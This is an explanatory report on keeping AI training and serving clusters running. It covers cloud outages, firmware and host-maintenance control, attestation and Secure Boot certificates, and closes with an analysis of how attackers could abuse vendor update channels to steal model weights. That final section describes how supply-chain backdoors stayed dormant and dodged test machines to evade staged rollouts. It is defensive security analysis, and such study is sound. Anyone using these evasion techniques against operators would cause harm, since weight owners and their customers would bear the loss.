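365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) summarises Microsoft's final report, dated 20 November. According to the summary, the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Exchange Online carried too much traffic to switch to Microsoft's other gateway, so its customers had to wait.

### Static stability

A system has static stability if the work it is already doing continues when its control plane fails. Running virtual machines usually have it. Existing sessions of Cloudflare's login service also had it on 18 November, so people who had already signed in could keep working, although new logins failed.

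Static stability requires preparation before an outage. A server needs a local copy of its settings so that it can restart without fetching them. A service needs enough spare capacity already running, because it may be unable to add more during the outage. Credentials have to stay valid for longer than the outage lasts. Health checks should not restart a working program just because it cannot reach another service.

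An Azure outage that began on 30 September 2026 followed a pause in operating-system updates for a group of network gateways, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time instead of in gradual stages. As the gateways restarted, they all requested their settings from a control plane and overloaded it.

Some of them were ExpressRoute gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure. The update system marked these gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings, then restarted their backups, and some customers lost the connection altogether. Each gateway had a saved copy of its last good settings but used it only after about 30 minutes of failed requests. Using the copy immediately could have made the interruption much shorter. Microsoft says there was "nothing that customers could have done to avoid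 or minimize impact".

One day earlier, a badly designed health check had prolonged an outage of hosted AI models in Azure's Sweden Central region. A planned software release cleared a store of frequently used data at a busy time, and requests to the system behind it rose to about 20 times their normal level. That system ran out of network connections. The database it used was working, but the health check required a connection to it, so Azure kept restarting copies of the system that could not connect. The restarts left even fewer copies to handle the traffic. Service recovered after engineers removed the database from the health check, and the disruption lasted almost six hours.

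Static stability can also be temporary. BTW Media recounts that in a Google outage in June 2019, the network kept working for several minutes without its control plane. Then the routes between some locations disappeared and traffic began to fail.

Saved settings also don't help if they are bad, as they were on 29 October 2025. Old settings can be unsafe too. If a login system keeps accepting existing sessions during an outage, it may accept those of an employee whose access an administrator has just tried to revoke. Designers therefore have to choose whether each check fails open, allowing the request when it cannot get an answer, or fails closed, refusing it. BTW Media argues that a quota check can reasonably fail open, since the provider can correct the accounts later, but that an authorisation check that fails open could do more harm than downtime. For a store of model weights, failing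 closed is the safer choice.

### What would keep running in an AI cluster

The products affected in each incident give a reasonable idea of how it would affect a cluster that trains or serves AI models. In the table, the cluster is assumed to run on the provider with the outage or to receive its users' traffic through that provider. Entries read "may fail" because many of the failures were intermittent.

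| Function | API checks fail, as at Google Cloud in June 2025 | Traffic network fails, as at Azure Front Door and Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Training on nodes that are already running | Continues | Continues |
| Saving checkpoints to the provider's storage | May fail | Continues, unless that storage traffic uses the failed network |
| Creating a node to replace a broken one | May fail | May fail if the node needs an image from an affected registry |
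| Decrypting data with keys that the provider holds | May fail | Usually continues |
| New staff logins | May fail | May fail |
| Answering users with model copies already running | The copies continue, but each login or storage call may fail | The copies continue, but users cannot reach them |
| Adding model copies for extra traffic | May fail | May fail, for the same reason as new nodes |
| Using a model that the provider hosts | May fail | Depends on how requests reach the model |

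A Microsoft 365 outage would do less direct damage because training and serving would continue. But alerts sent by email could arrive late or not at all, so an operator needs another way to reach its engineers.

In an outage like the GKE failure of September 2025, training on a fixed set of nodes continues only until one of them breaks. Suppose a job uses 2,000 nodes and each node breaks down once every two years on average. The expected number of breakdowns during a three-hour outage is 2,000 × 3 / 17,520, or about 0.34, which gives a 29% chance of at least one. If the job normally saves a checkpoint every hour but can't reach storage during the outage, it could lose up to four hours of work on every node when one breaks down, including up to an hour from before the outage.

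The operator can reduce this risk by keeping a few spare nodes running in the cluster, with the container image already on their disks. Google's list of affected products in June 2025 included Compute Engine, which creates virtual machines, but not GKE, so a spare node could probably have taken over. The job can also write checkpoints to disks inside the cluster and upload them later. Its code has to tolerate failed uploads so that a storage problem doesn't stop the training run.

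Operators need spare capacity in place before an outage. When a Google data centre in London lost power in October 2026, Kubernetes clusters spread over several sites tried to replace their lost nodes at neighbouring ones. According to Google Cloud (2026), limited capacity there held back the replacements, and overloaded APIs slowed them further. Operators would face the same shortage if a bad update, rather than a power failure, took out a site.

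A serving cluster's weak point is the network that carries its traffic. If that network fails, users may see only error pages while healthy GPUs sit idle. An operator could prepare a second route that bypasses the network, but that route may lack the network's protection against attacks and can be difficult to switch to during an outage. On 18 November, for example, most Cloudflare customers who were not already signed in could not log in to the dashboard where they change their settings.

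Operators that use hosted models depend on still more shared systems. On 27 February 2026, Google Cloud changed the configuration of a safety filter that all Gemini models use. The filter lost capacity, and customers of every Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI service saw more errors for almost two hours. An operator that serves its own model with its own filter can stage changes to both.

### What the providers promised and what they have delivered

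Cloudflare has reported the most progress. In spring 2026, it announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors for problems and reverses bad changes automatically. It handles both data files like the one from November and settings like the one from December. If a machine cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the old one where possible. Updates to some systems go to free customers first, so that problems can be found before paying customers receive them. On 7 April 2026, Cloudflare also held a drill in which more than 200 staff practised working without its usual tools.

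This is Cloudflare's own account. The company says internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", but it does not list the exceptions.

Microsoft had finished several Front Door repairs by December 2025. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, which should reveal this kind of fault within 10 seconds at each stage. If a master process crashes, its workers keep serving traffic with the old settings. Microsoft also added more rollout stages and more time to watch for faults during the rollout, so a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach every location instead of 5–10.

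Microsoft was still planning other repairs at that point. The main one was a separate process on each server, nicknamed the Food Taster, that loads new settings before the processes that handle real traffic do. Microsoft expected to have the Food Taster in January 2026, faster recovery by March and better separation between customers by June. It hoped to shorten the 45 minutes again once the Food Taster was running, so customers would lose some of the added bake time.

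Microsoft had also moved a group of its own critical services to a separate Front Door fleet that ran on day-old settings. This gives Microsoft a full day to detect a bad change elsewhere before it reaches those services. Tiwari and colleagues do not mention a similar option for customers.

Google made broader promises after Service Control failed in June 2025. It froze changes to that system and promised to copy global data in stages, put new features in critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and let Service Control keep accepting requests when one of its checks breaks. It also promised to audit its systems for randomised backoff and keep its status page working during outages. BTW Media argued in July 2026 that Google should publish which of these measures it has completed and how it tested them, because customers cannot otherwise tell whether the risk has fallen. The safety-filter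 outage of February 2026 is weak evidence about that risk because it involved a different system, but it shows that one configuration change at Google could still disrupt customers across several regions. Google responded to that outage by promising mandatory validation checks in its rollout process.

The newest promises will take longer to judge. Microsoft expects to finish its improvements to the Azure gateway control plane by June 2027. Its planned repairs to the Microsoft 365 gateway also run into 2027, and some have no date yet.

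## Who decides when firmware and host software change?

Besides its main processors, each physical server in a cluster contains several smaller computers that run their own firmware, which is software stored in a hardware component. A firmware fault can stop a training job even if the operator has pinned the version of everything in the operating system. Control over firmware depends mostly on who owns the machine.

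### The parts that need updates

On a machine that the operator owns, updates usually arrive as follows.

| Part | How an update usually arrives | Does it need a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU or other accelerator firmware | A file from the maker, sent through the management chip or a program on the server | Yes, often with the power fully off |
| Accelerator driver, which lets the operating system use the accelerator | A package for the operating system | Every program using the accelerator has to stop, and often the server reboots |
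| BIOS, the firmware that starts the server | A file from the server's maker | Yes |
| Processor microcode, which corrects how the processor carries out instructions | Part of a BIOS update, or a package that the operating system loads at each start | Usually |
| Network card | The maker's update tool | Usually a reset of the card, which cuts its connections |
| Data-processing unit, a network card with its own processors and operating system | Separate updates for its firmware and its operating system | The unit restarts, and sometimes the server too |
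| Management chip, which controls the server remotely | A file sent over the chip's own network connection | The chip restarts, but the server usually keeps running |
| Disk | The maker's tool or the operating system | Depends on the model |

Operators have to test some firmware and host software together. According to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, a 2026 driver for data-center GPUs won't start on some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, if their firmware is older than version 96.00.68.00. An operator that tried this driver only on its newest machines could miss the problem, so the canary should include every firmware version in the fleet.

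### Owned machines, bare metal and virtual machines

An operator that owns its servers can usually stage firmware like any other update, with no deadline for installing it. The operator rarely sees the source code, so it learns about changes mainly from release notes and its own tests.

Rented bare metal is a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. The customer installs its own operating system and drivers but doesn't control the firmware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how Amazon keeps that control. Nitro is a set of AWS-designed cards and chips that connect each server to storage and the network. One chip intercepts every attempt to write to the server's firmware storage and stops the main processors from changing it. Without this protection, a customer could install malicious firmware that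 would remain on the server for the next customer.

When the server starts, the Nitro Controller first checks its own firmware, then the BIOS and the management chip's firmware. It holds the main processors in reset until the checks pass. A rented bare metal machine can take 20 minutes or more to become available because AWS verifies all its hardware and firmware at startup.

On a virtual machine, the provider also controls the hypervisor.

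| What changes | Owned machine | Bare metal from AWS | Cloud virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and accelerator driver | Operator | Operator | Usually the operator |
| Hypervisor | Operator, if it uses one | Operator, if it uses one | Provider |
| BIOS and component firmware | Operator | Provider | Provider |
| Timing of maintenance restarts | Operator | Provider, with some choice for the customer | Provider, with some choice for the customer |

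On a GPU virtual machine, the customer usually chooses the driver, and the provider chooses the firmware that the driver has to work with. If the customer wants NVIDIA's 2026 driver but the host has an affected GPU with old firmware, the customer has to either wait for the provider to update it or move to another machine. Maintenance can also update the firmware while the customer's driver stays pinned, so it makes sense to run a short test job after each maintenance event before returning the machine to a large training run.

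### Why GPU machines have to stop

Cloud providers can maintain most hosts without restarting the virtual machines on them. They use live migration, which moves a running machine to another host. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes three stages:

1. The machine keeps running on the old host while Google copies its memory to the new one and tracks what changes in the meantime.
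2. Google pauses the machine, typically for much less than a second, and sends the remaining changes.
3. The machine resumes on the new host, and the old host forwards network traffic until the network has caught up.

The first stage works only if copying is faster than change. Suppose a machine has M gigabytes of memory, the network carries B gigabytes per second, and the machine's programs change D gigabytes per second. Copying everything once takes M/B seconds, and by then the programs have changed about M × (D/B) gigabytes. After n rounds of copying, the amount left is:

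remaining data = M × (D/B)ⁿ

With 100 GB of memory that changes at 1 GB per second and a network speed of 10 GB per second, three rounds of copying leave 0.1 GB. Google could send that in a hundredth of a second. If memory changes faster than the network can send it, the remainder never shrinks.

GPUs make this much harder. The hypervisor usually gives the virtual machine direct access to the GPU for speed, so it can't track changes in the GPU's memory as it does in ordinary memory. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs also has 640 GB of GPU memory, and a training job may rewrite much of it every few seconds.

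Google doesn't offer live migration for machines with GPUs, machines with its own TPU accelerators, or most confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory to keep the provider from reading it. It also excludes machines whose network cards read and write other machines' memory directly. Google argues that migration would severely slow programs on those machines and that restarting from a checkpoint is better. Microsoft excludes Azure's N series, which includes its GPU machines, from live migration and from updates that pause a machine while preserving its memory.

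### Notice and scheduling in 2026

Because GPU machines have to stop, the customer's main concern is how much warning it gets and whether it can choose the time.

| Machines | Usual notice of planned maintenance | Choice of time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's A4, A4X and most A3 types | 90 days | The customer can start it early |
| Google's A3 Edge | 7 days | The customer can start it early |
| Google's other GPU machines | At least one hour, longer for some types | Depends on the type |
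| Amazon | Varies by event | The customer can postpone some events until a deadline, or restart early |
| Microsoft | About 35 days in which the customer can act | The customer chooses a time in that period, then Microsoft does |

The 90-day notice comes from Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*. Google usually leaves at least 90 days between planned events on the same machine, but doesn't guarantee that gap. If a GPU overheats or a network link fails, Google may give only a few hours' notice, or seven days if the customer has enabled emergency notifications.

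Google marks many maintenance events with a field called "canReschedule". Google Cloud's *Monitor and plan for a host maintenance event* defines it as the ability to start the maintenance early, though the name suggests that the customer could also postpone it. In Google's examples, the planned start and the latest possible start are at most one second apart.

Older or smaller GPU machines may stop far more often. Google Cloud now gives a typical interval of about two weeks for GPU machines in general, while an earlier edition, *Handling GPU host maintenance events*, gave a month. The final warning comes 60 minutes ahead for most GPUs but only 10 minutes ahead for A4, A4X and A3 Ultra machines. Software has to watch for that warning and save a checkpoint automatically, because staff may not react in time.

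Google also gives conflicting guidance on local disks. According to its general GPU guide, data on these disks is unrecoverable after maintenance, but its table for newer machines lists the data as persisting on A4, A4X and most A3 types. It is safer to copy checkpoints elsewhere before maintenance begins.

Amazon schedules maintenance events to replace failing or old hardware and to apply some updates, such as BIOS updates, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page*. Customers can define weekly windows for these events. They can postpone an event only if it has a deadline, and only until that deadline. In an example from AWS's *Reschedule scheduled events that affect your Amazon EC2 instances*, a reboot planned for 14 March has a deadline of 5 April, so it can be delayed by up to 22 days. An old answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's customer forum, gave 14 days as the typical notice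 for non-critical events, with up to 14 more if the customer postponed them.

An Amazon customer can also act early by stopping the machine and starting it again, which moves it to a different host but erases its local disks. Since May 2025, an ordinary reboot before a scheduled reboot event can move some machines too, according to AWS's *Announcing customer-initiated reboot migrations for EC2 Scheduled Events* (2025). AWS turned this on by default only for machines without local disks. Amazon's large P5 GPU machines have local disks, so a reboot may not clear their scheduled events.

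When non-urgent maintenance requires a reboot, Microsoft gives customers 35 days to move the machine to an updated host, though moving it erases the data on its temporary disk. Microsoft's newer guide for Azure in China lists only 14 days when Microsoft is retiring the hardware. After the period ends, Microsoft schedules the work.

Azure machines also receive a final warning through a local web address. Microsoft's *Azure Metadata Service* gives the minimum notice as 15 minutes for a pause or reboot and 10 minutes for a move to another host, although it can occasionally be as short as 30 seconds. There is no warning after a hardware failure. The customer can approve the event to start it sooner, but cannot reject it. If the customer doesn't reply, the event goes ahead at the planned time.

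A customer that wants more control can rent an isolated machine or a dedicated host, which is a physical server it doesn't share with other customers. The customer can then schedule even the updates that don't need a restart, but Microsoft applies them automatically after 35 days.

Network and power maintenance affects customers in a similar way. AWS's *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for maintenance* describes network events, which briefly disconnect a machine, and power events, which take it offline and reboot it. An operator with its own data center avoids these events but has to manage the network and power equipment itself. It should ask whether the maker of a cooling or power controller can update it remotely, and whether staff can block the update, before connecting the controller to the maker's cloud service.

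### Host maintenance during a 100-day run

Host maintenance could still interrupt the 100-day training run on GKE (7 December 2026 to 17 March 2027), because maintenance exclusions don't cover the hosts.

Suppose the run uses 250 of Google's A3 Ultra machines, and none has a maintenance notice on the first day. With 90 days' notice, planned maintenance could not begin before 7 March, ten days before the run ends. If some machines already have a notice, the operator can start their maintenance before the run and probably avoid more planned maintenance on them until March.

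It's important to maintain the machines together, because the whole job stops whenever one of them does. Suppose each stop takes 20 minutes, while the job saves a checkpoint, brings in a spare machine and resumes. If Google maintains the 250 machines at 250 different times, the job loses about 83 hours. The operator can instead save one checkpoint, pause the job and start maintenance on every machine at once, so that the job loses only the time until the slowest machine returns. But any fault in the new firmware would then reach the whole cluster, so a few machines should be updated first and run a test job before the rest are updated.

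GPU machines that stop for maintenance every two weeks would each stop about seven times during the same run. For a long job, the maintenance schedule can matter as much as the GPU's speed.

Maintenance can also become more frequent without warning. In November 2020, Google Cloud told customers in *Elevated frequency of Host Maintenance events on GCE instances* that some machines with GPUs and local disks had been stopping unusually often since August. Google was preparing a firmware rollout to fix this, and advised customers to switch to V100 GPUs, which did not have the problem, until the fix was ready.

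### Updates that don't interrupt anything

AWS can replace the whole Nitro hypervisor while customers' machines keep running on it, and can update the critical firmware on its Nitro cards without stopping the server. AWS says the effect on performance is almost imperceptible and that it no longer has to weigh customers' downtime against the urgency of a security fix.

Live updates are good for uptime, but customers have less control over them than over a reboot. AWS notifies customers of scheduled events and sometimes lets them postpone those events, but it documents no similar notice or option to delay for live updates. If a live update slowed network traffic slightly, an operator might see only longer training steps and find no change in its own software versions to explain them.

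AWS stages these changes itself. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes reviews by several people, automated tests, and releases in waves across regions and availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers within a region. Unusual behavior triggers an automatic rollback. This staging protects AWS's customers as a whole better than it protects one large training cluster. The machines in such a cluster need very fast connections to each other, so they normally sit in one zone, and a wave that covered the zone could reach all of them.

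### Firmware that can't go back

Even an operator that owns its machines may be unable to reverse a firmware update. Many components have rollback protection. Like the car-software scheme, it blocks old versions so that attackers can't reinstall one with a known security hole.

A common design gives each firmware file a security number and stores a minimum in the chip. The chip accepts a file only if:

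security number of the file ≥ minimum stored in the chip

Suppose version 5 has security number 2 and version 6, which fixes a serious security hole, has number 3. Once version 6 is running, the chip raises its minimum to 3 and no longer accepts version 5. Some chips store the minimum in fuses, tiny connections that they burn out permanently, so not even the manufacturer can lower it. If a release has no important security fixes, the manufacturer can leave the number unchanged so that the operator can still go back to the previous version.

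NVIDIA's firmware for its HGX Hopper boards, which carry several GPUs, has a one-way upgrade of this kind. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support going back from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its confidential-computing features. NVIDIA doesn't explain there whether the hardware blocks the older version or the company just won't support it. An operator should find out which before upgrading, because an unsupported rollback might still be useful in an emergency.

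The same matrix shows why an operator might want to return to an earlier version. NVIDIA tells customers who use one protected mode to choose version 1.7.0, because 1.6.0 may cause a GPU to disappear from the server during startup. If a later version had a similar fault, customers on 1.8.0 would have to wait for a new release. Yet some features require the upgrade. On H100 and H200 GPUs, for example, NVIDIA requires at least 1.8.0 to run several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU.

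A firmware update that the operator cannot roll back needs a longer bake time than an ordinary one. The operator also has to read the release notes for each step, because the first three rings offer no protection if the whole fleet installs an irreversible update before a slow fault appears. A replacement board may also arrive with firmware that the operator has not yet approved and cannot roll back to the older version.

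### Using attestation to detect a change

Attestation lets an operator check which firmware a component is running without simply trusting the provider's word. The component produces a signed report of its own state. NVIDIA uses this in confidential computing, which protects data from the owner of the host while programs are using it. For a GPU, the check works roughly like this:

1. A program called the verifier sends the GPU a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
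2. The GPU collects measurements of its firmware and settings, many of them hashes, and signs them together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, the results that NVIDIA expects from genuine firmware and drivers.
5. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved.

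According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the GPU's firmware, its state during startup and operation, and the small programs that the driver loads into it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the result also includes the driver and firmware version numbers. An operator can save these numbers when a job starts and compare them after each maintenance event to see whether the provider has changed the GPU's firmware.

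Attestation doesn't give advance notice of changes, and neither a passing result nor a valid signature shows that the firmware works. The GPU's attestation report leaves out much of the host. In Intel's design for confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel's service verifies the protected virtual machine and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU, so the operator depends on both companies.

An operator can use NVIDIA's verification service or run the verifier itself with a saved file of reference values, but NVIDIA still creates and signs those values. IETF, the internet standards body, lists GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network-card firmware and switches among the items NVIDIA publishes values for. For network devices, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explicitly allows custom verifiers. But NVIDIA (2026) doesn't support replacing its attestation certificates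 on the security chips with anyone else's.

### How a vendor can reject an installed version

NVIDIA can make a GPU fail attestation by revoking a certificate, without sending anything to the machine. It signs the reference values for each driver and firmware version with a certificate, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that the verifier checks whether that certificate is still valid. If NVIDIA has revoked it, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says the installed version is "no longer usable" and the customer must change to another. If the revoked certificate belongs to the GPU itself, the guide recommends replacing the device.

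The effect of a failed check depends on how the operator uses the result, because the failure itself doesn't turn the GPU off. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights, and its key server releases the decryption key only to machines whose GPUs pass. 500 machines pass and load the model, and the next day NVIDIA revokes the firmware version they all run. Machines that already have the key can continue, but any machine that restarts will fail the check and receive no key. If a fault forces the whole job to restart, none of the 500 machines can load the weights.

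The operator then cannot use the machine with its pinned firmware and needs a version that NVIDIA still accepts. It can install a newer version, if one exists, on its own machines, but on cloud machines it has to wait for the provider. Rollback protection may prevent it from returning to an older version that NVIDIA still accepts.

Revocation also helps protect the weights. If attackers can use a firmware flaw to read protected memory, a key server that keeps accepting that firmware could expose them. The operator has to decide in advance which risk it prefers. Its key server could reject revoked firmware at once, or it could alert staff and accept the old version for, say, 48 hours on machines in a locked data center. The second policy requires the operator to control the verifier, or at least the rule that interprets its result. The vendor can respond more mildly with a certificate hold,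 a status that the issuer can lift later.

Attestation can also fail when nobody has found a security problem. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off faulty memory channels, but it warns that the repair alters the GPU's measurements and can cause failures with drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12. The common edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says a check also fails if the verifier can't find reference values for the installed version.

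The vendor's service can also change. On 5 August 2025, NVIDIA made an incompatible change to how programs identify themselves to its revocation service. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists version 2.6.2 of its verification software as the minimum for the new method. An operator that had pinned an older version and used the old method would have had to update it. Before making attestation a condition for starting a job, operators should test what happens when the vendor's service is down, rejects the request or returns a revoked status.

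### The Secure Boot certificates of 2026

Secure Boot is another check that depends on a vendor's certificates. When a machine starts, its firmware runs the first part of the operating system only if that part has a trusted signature. Most PCs and many servers trust certificates from Microsoft. Some of these certificates began to expire in late June 2026, and Microsoft has been replacing them with 2023 certificates.

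The update changes firmware trust even when it installs no new firmware program, because it writes new certificates into the machine's firmware settings. These certificates determine which operating systems the machine will start. Linux clusters can depend on them too, because many Linux systems start with a small program that Microsoft has signed.

The expiry date doesn't normally stop a working machine, because firmware generally doesn't check the date when it verifies a signature. But a machine that has only the old certificates will reject a new startup program signed only under the new ones. An operator could therefore postpone the certificate update without any visible effect, install a routine operating-system update months later and find that the machine won't start.

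Installing the certificates carries its own risk, because some hardware doesn't handle the update properly and may fail to boot. *CrowdStrike Secure Boot Lifecycle Management Content Pack* (Mabel_Gomes, 2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, describes a CrowdStrike tool for managing the change on Windows machines. The tool shows which machines have the 2023 certificate and which updates have failed. Administrators can opt machines in to a gradual rollout that Microsoft manages, or block the update on hardware with known problems.

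Customers could delay this change and, on some machines, refuse it, but they couldn't move the expiry date. They also had to prepare other systems that rely on the startup settings, because new certificates alter the measurements a machine records as it starts. A server that releases disk-encryption keys only for known measurements may not release them to an updated machine. Operators can avoid this by updating one machine of each hardware type first and recording its new measurements before they update the rest.

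## Could an attacker use a vendor's update channel to steal model weights?

The outages described so far were accidents, but an attacker who gained control of the same update channels could do harm on purpose. In an AI cluster, the obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Such a theft looks possible in principle, and attackers have used vendors' channels for spying and sabotage elsewhere, but no public case has turned up of attackers stealing model weights this way.

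### The argument in four steps

1. A vendor can change privileged software in the cluster without the operator's consent.
2. Whoever controls the vendor's channel can do the same.
3. The changed software can read the weights, in memory or in storage.
4. The software can get the weights out of the cluster.

Step 1 is true of the host software beneath a cloud machine and of control-plane patches on Amazon EKS, but false for packages that an operator installs from its own server. It is partly true of security agents, because their update channels differ in what they can carry. CrowdStrike customers can hold back new versions of its sensor. If CrowdStrike is right that its content files can only match text against patterns, an attacker who could send only those files could do far less than one who could send a new sensor version. Some vendors can also send commands straight to machines, and a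 policy that covers only new versions doesn't restrict those commands.

Step 2 requires more than breaking into a download server, because most machines check an update's signature. But attackers have obtained genuine signatures. At SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, they inserted their own code while the company's automated system was building the program, without changing the source code. SolarWinds then signed the result and released it as its own. A dishonest employee might be able to do something similar, and a government might order the vendor to do it.

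Step 3 depends on where the software runs. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if someone steals the disk, but a machine has to decrypt them before it can run the model. On an ordinary Linux node, software in the kernel can generally read other programs' memory, and it can often use the credentials a job uses to fetch its weights. Someone who controlled the cluster's Kubernetes control plane could start a program with access to the same storage, without needing to read memory.

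Confidential computing hides a virtual machine's memory from the host, so it helps protect the weights against a bad update to the provider's hypervisor, but not against one to a security agent running inside the same virtual machine as the weights. Firmware attestation would not normally reveal what that agent was doing.

### Getting the weights out

An operator usually has the best chance of stopping a theft at step 4. SolarWinds says its attackers' code could not affect customers who had installed it on a server without internet access, because the code could not contact the attackers.

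But many agents need a connection to their vendor, and an attacker can use that connection. ESET (2017) found that in a 2017 attack through the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc, malicious code used the program's regular update checks to receive commands and send back the data it had collected. All of that traffic went to the vendor's official server, so a firewall that let the program contact only its vendor would not have stopped it.

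An operator can avoid this by copying updates to its own server and giving the nodes no route to the internet. This works well for packages and some security definitions, but badly for an agent that sends activity records to the vendor's cloud, because the operator has to allow regular outgoing data.

The size of a large model helps the defender. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time needed to copy it out is:

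time = size of the weights / permitted outgoing rate

Copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take about 56 hours at 10 megabytes per second, or about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. A model with 70 billion parameters would take less than four hours at 10 megabytes per second. The rate limit has to cover the whole cluster, because a limit on each machine allows a total that grows with the number of machines.

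Host software is a harder case because it carries the customer's network traffic. A firewall inside the virtual machine cannot control what the host sends, so the customer depends on confidential computing and the provider's controls.

### Five attacks on customers through their vendors

No one has reported that any of these attacks targeted model weights, but they show how attackers use a vendor's access once they have it.

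| Attack | Who controlled the timing | How many received it | How many the attackers selected | Could customer staging have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | The attackers, through automatic updates | Total unknown; over 2,000 Ukrainian companies affected | No sign of selection in the final attack | Yes, with a delay of about a week |
| ASUS, 2018 | ASUS's updater, which the attackers had altered | Over 57,000 known; perhaps more than a million | More than 600 machines | Hardly |
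| SolarWinds, 2020 | Customers | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 | Only with a delay of many months |
| Viasat, 2022 | The attackers | 40,000 to 45,000 modems disabled | Unclear | No, customers had no such control |
| Notepad++, 2025 | The attackers, when a chosen machine fetched an update | About a dozen machines known | The same dozen | Hardly |

About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The software updated automatically (Rascagneres and Maynor, 2017). Attackers put a backdoor, hidden code that let them send commands, into updates released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. On 27 June they used it to spread NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was meant to destroy data. They had stolen an administrator's password and taken control of the update server. Cisco Talos saw the malware enter new organisations for only about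 three hours and 20 minutes.

A customer that installed every M.E.Doc update a week late would have had a clean version on 27 June, although NotPetya could still have spread to it from other machines on its network. But a customer that had pinned the 15 May version would have kept a backdoor that was absent from the update released two days later. ESET suspects that this clean update blunted an earlier ransomware attack, on 18 May, because most customers had already installed it.

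Viasat's customers had no such choice. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 satellite modems on the company's network, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine and disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Accounts differ on whether the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network used an update channel. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes legitimate management commands that overwrote data on many modems at once, and reports no evidence that the attackers used the normal update process. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023), citing a talk by Viasat's security chief, says the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send malware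 that wiped the modems. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used the update server but not its usual process. An operator that asks a vendor about updates should also ask what commands the vendor can send.

The other three attacks were much more selective. ASUS, a computer maker, preinstalls a program that automatically updates firmware, drivers and applications. Between June and November 2018, attackers used ASUS's servers to distribute a backdoored version signed with legitimate certificates. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) counts more than 57,000 Kaspersky users who installed it and estimates that the total may exceed a million. The malicious code contained a list of network-card addresses, which identify individual machines. Kaspersky extracted just over 600 of them, or about one for every 1,700 machines if a million people received the file.

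SolarWinds differs from the others because customers chose to install the release and could have tested it first, as some may have done. Between March and June 2020, up to 18,000 customers downloaded versions of its Orion program that contained a backdoor. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. SecurityWeek reports that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds had reason to prefer a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's count.

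In February 2026, the developers of Notepad++, a free text editor that many programmers use, disclosed that attackers had compromised its update system in 2025 through its hosting provider. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identifies about a dozen machines that the attackers tried to infect. They belonged to individuals in three countries, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky sees mainly its own customers' machines, so the real number was probably higher.

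### Why staging works less well against malice

An accidental fault isn't designed to avoid the canary machines, but an attacker can write code that behaves normally on every machine until it receives a command.

The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days after installation, according to *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020). It also stopped if the network's name matched one on a short list. Most of those names suggest test labs, which the researchers suspect are SolarWinds' own. They believe such checks helped the backdoor escape detection for seven months.

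An operator that released this update in three rings over 28 hours would have installed the backdoor on its whole fleet well before the backdoor activated. Three weeks between rings would have been longer than the inactive period, but the attackers left most customers alone even after it activated, so most canaries would still have shown little or nothing unusual.

A randomly chosen canary group would probably include none of the machines targeted in the ASUS attack, just as it would usually miss a fault that affects only a few machines. An attacker can further reduce the chance of detection by choosing targets that are unlikely to be test machines.

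A small canary limits the damage from an update that crashes machines, but a thief may need only one machine. If a canary node can read the full weights, stopping the rollout after the first ring doesn't limit the loss, and rolling back the update doesn't undo the theft. Testing privileged software is therefore safer on machines that hold a worthless model and have no credentials for the real one. Such a canary is less realistic and may miss some accidental faults, so the operator might need a second ring with real workloads to catch them.

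Delaying an update can still help if someone else discovers the attack first. In March 2026, attackers published a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs use many different AI models. Okta, which sells login software, says users were exposed from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC on 24 March, and that those who had pinned earlier versions were safe. Waiting one day before installing the new version would have been enough to avoid the attack.

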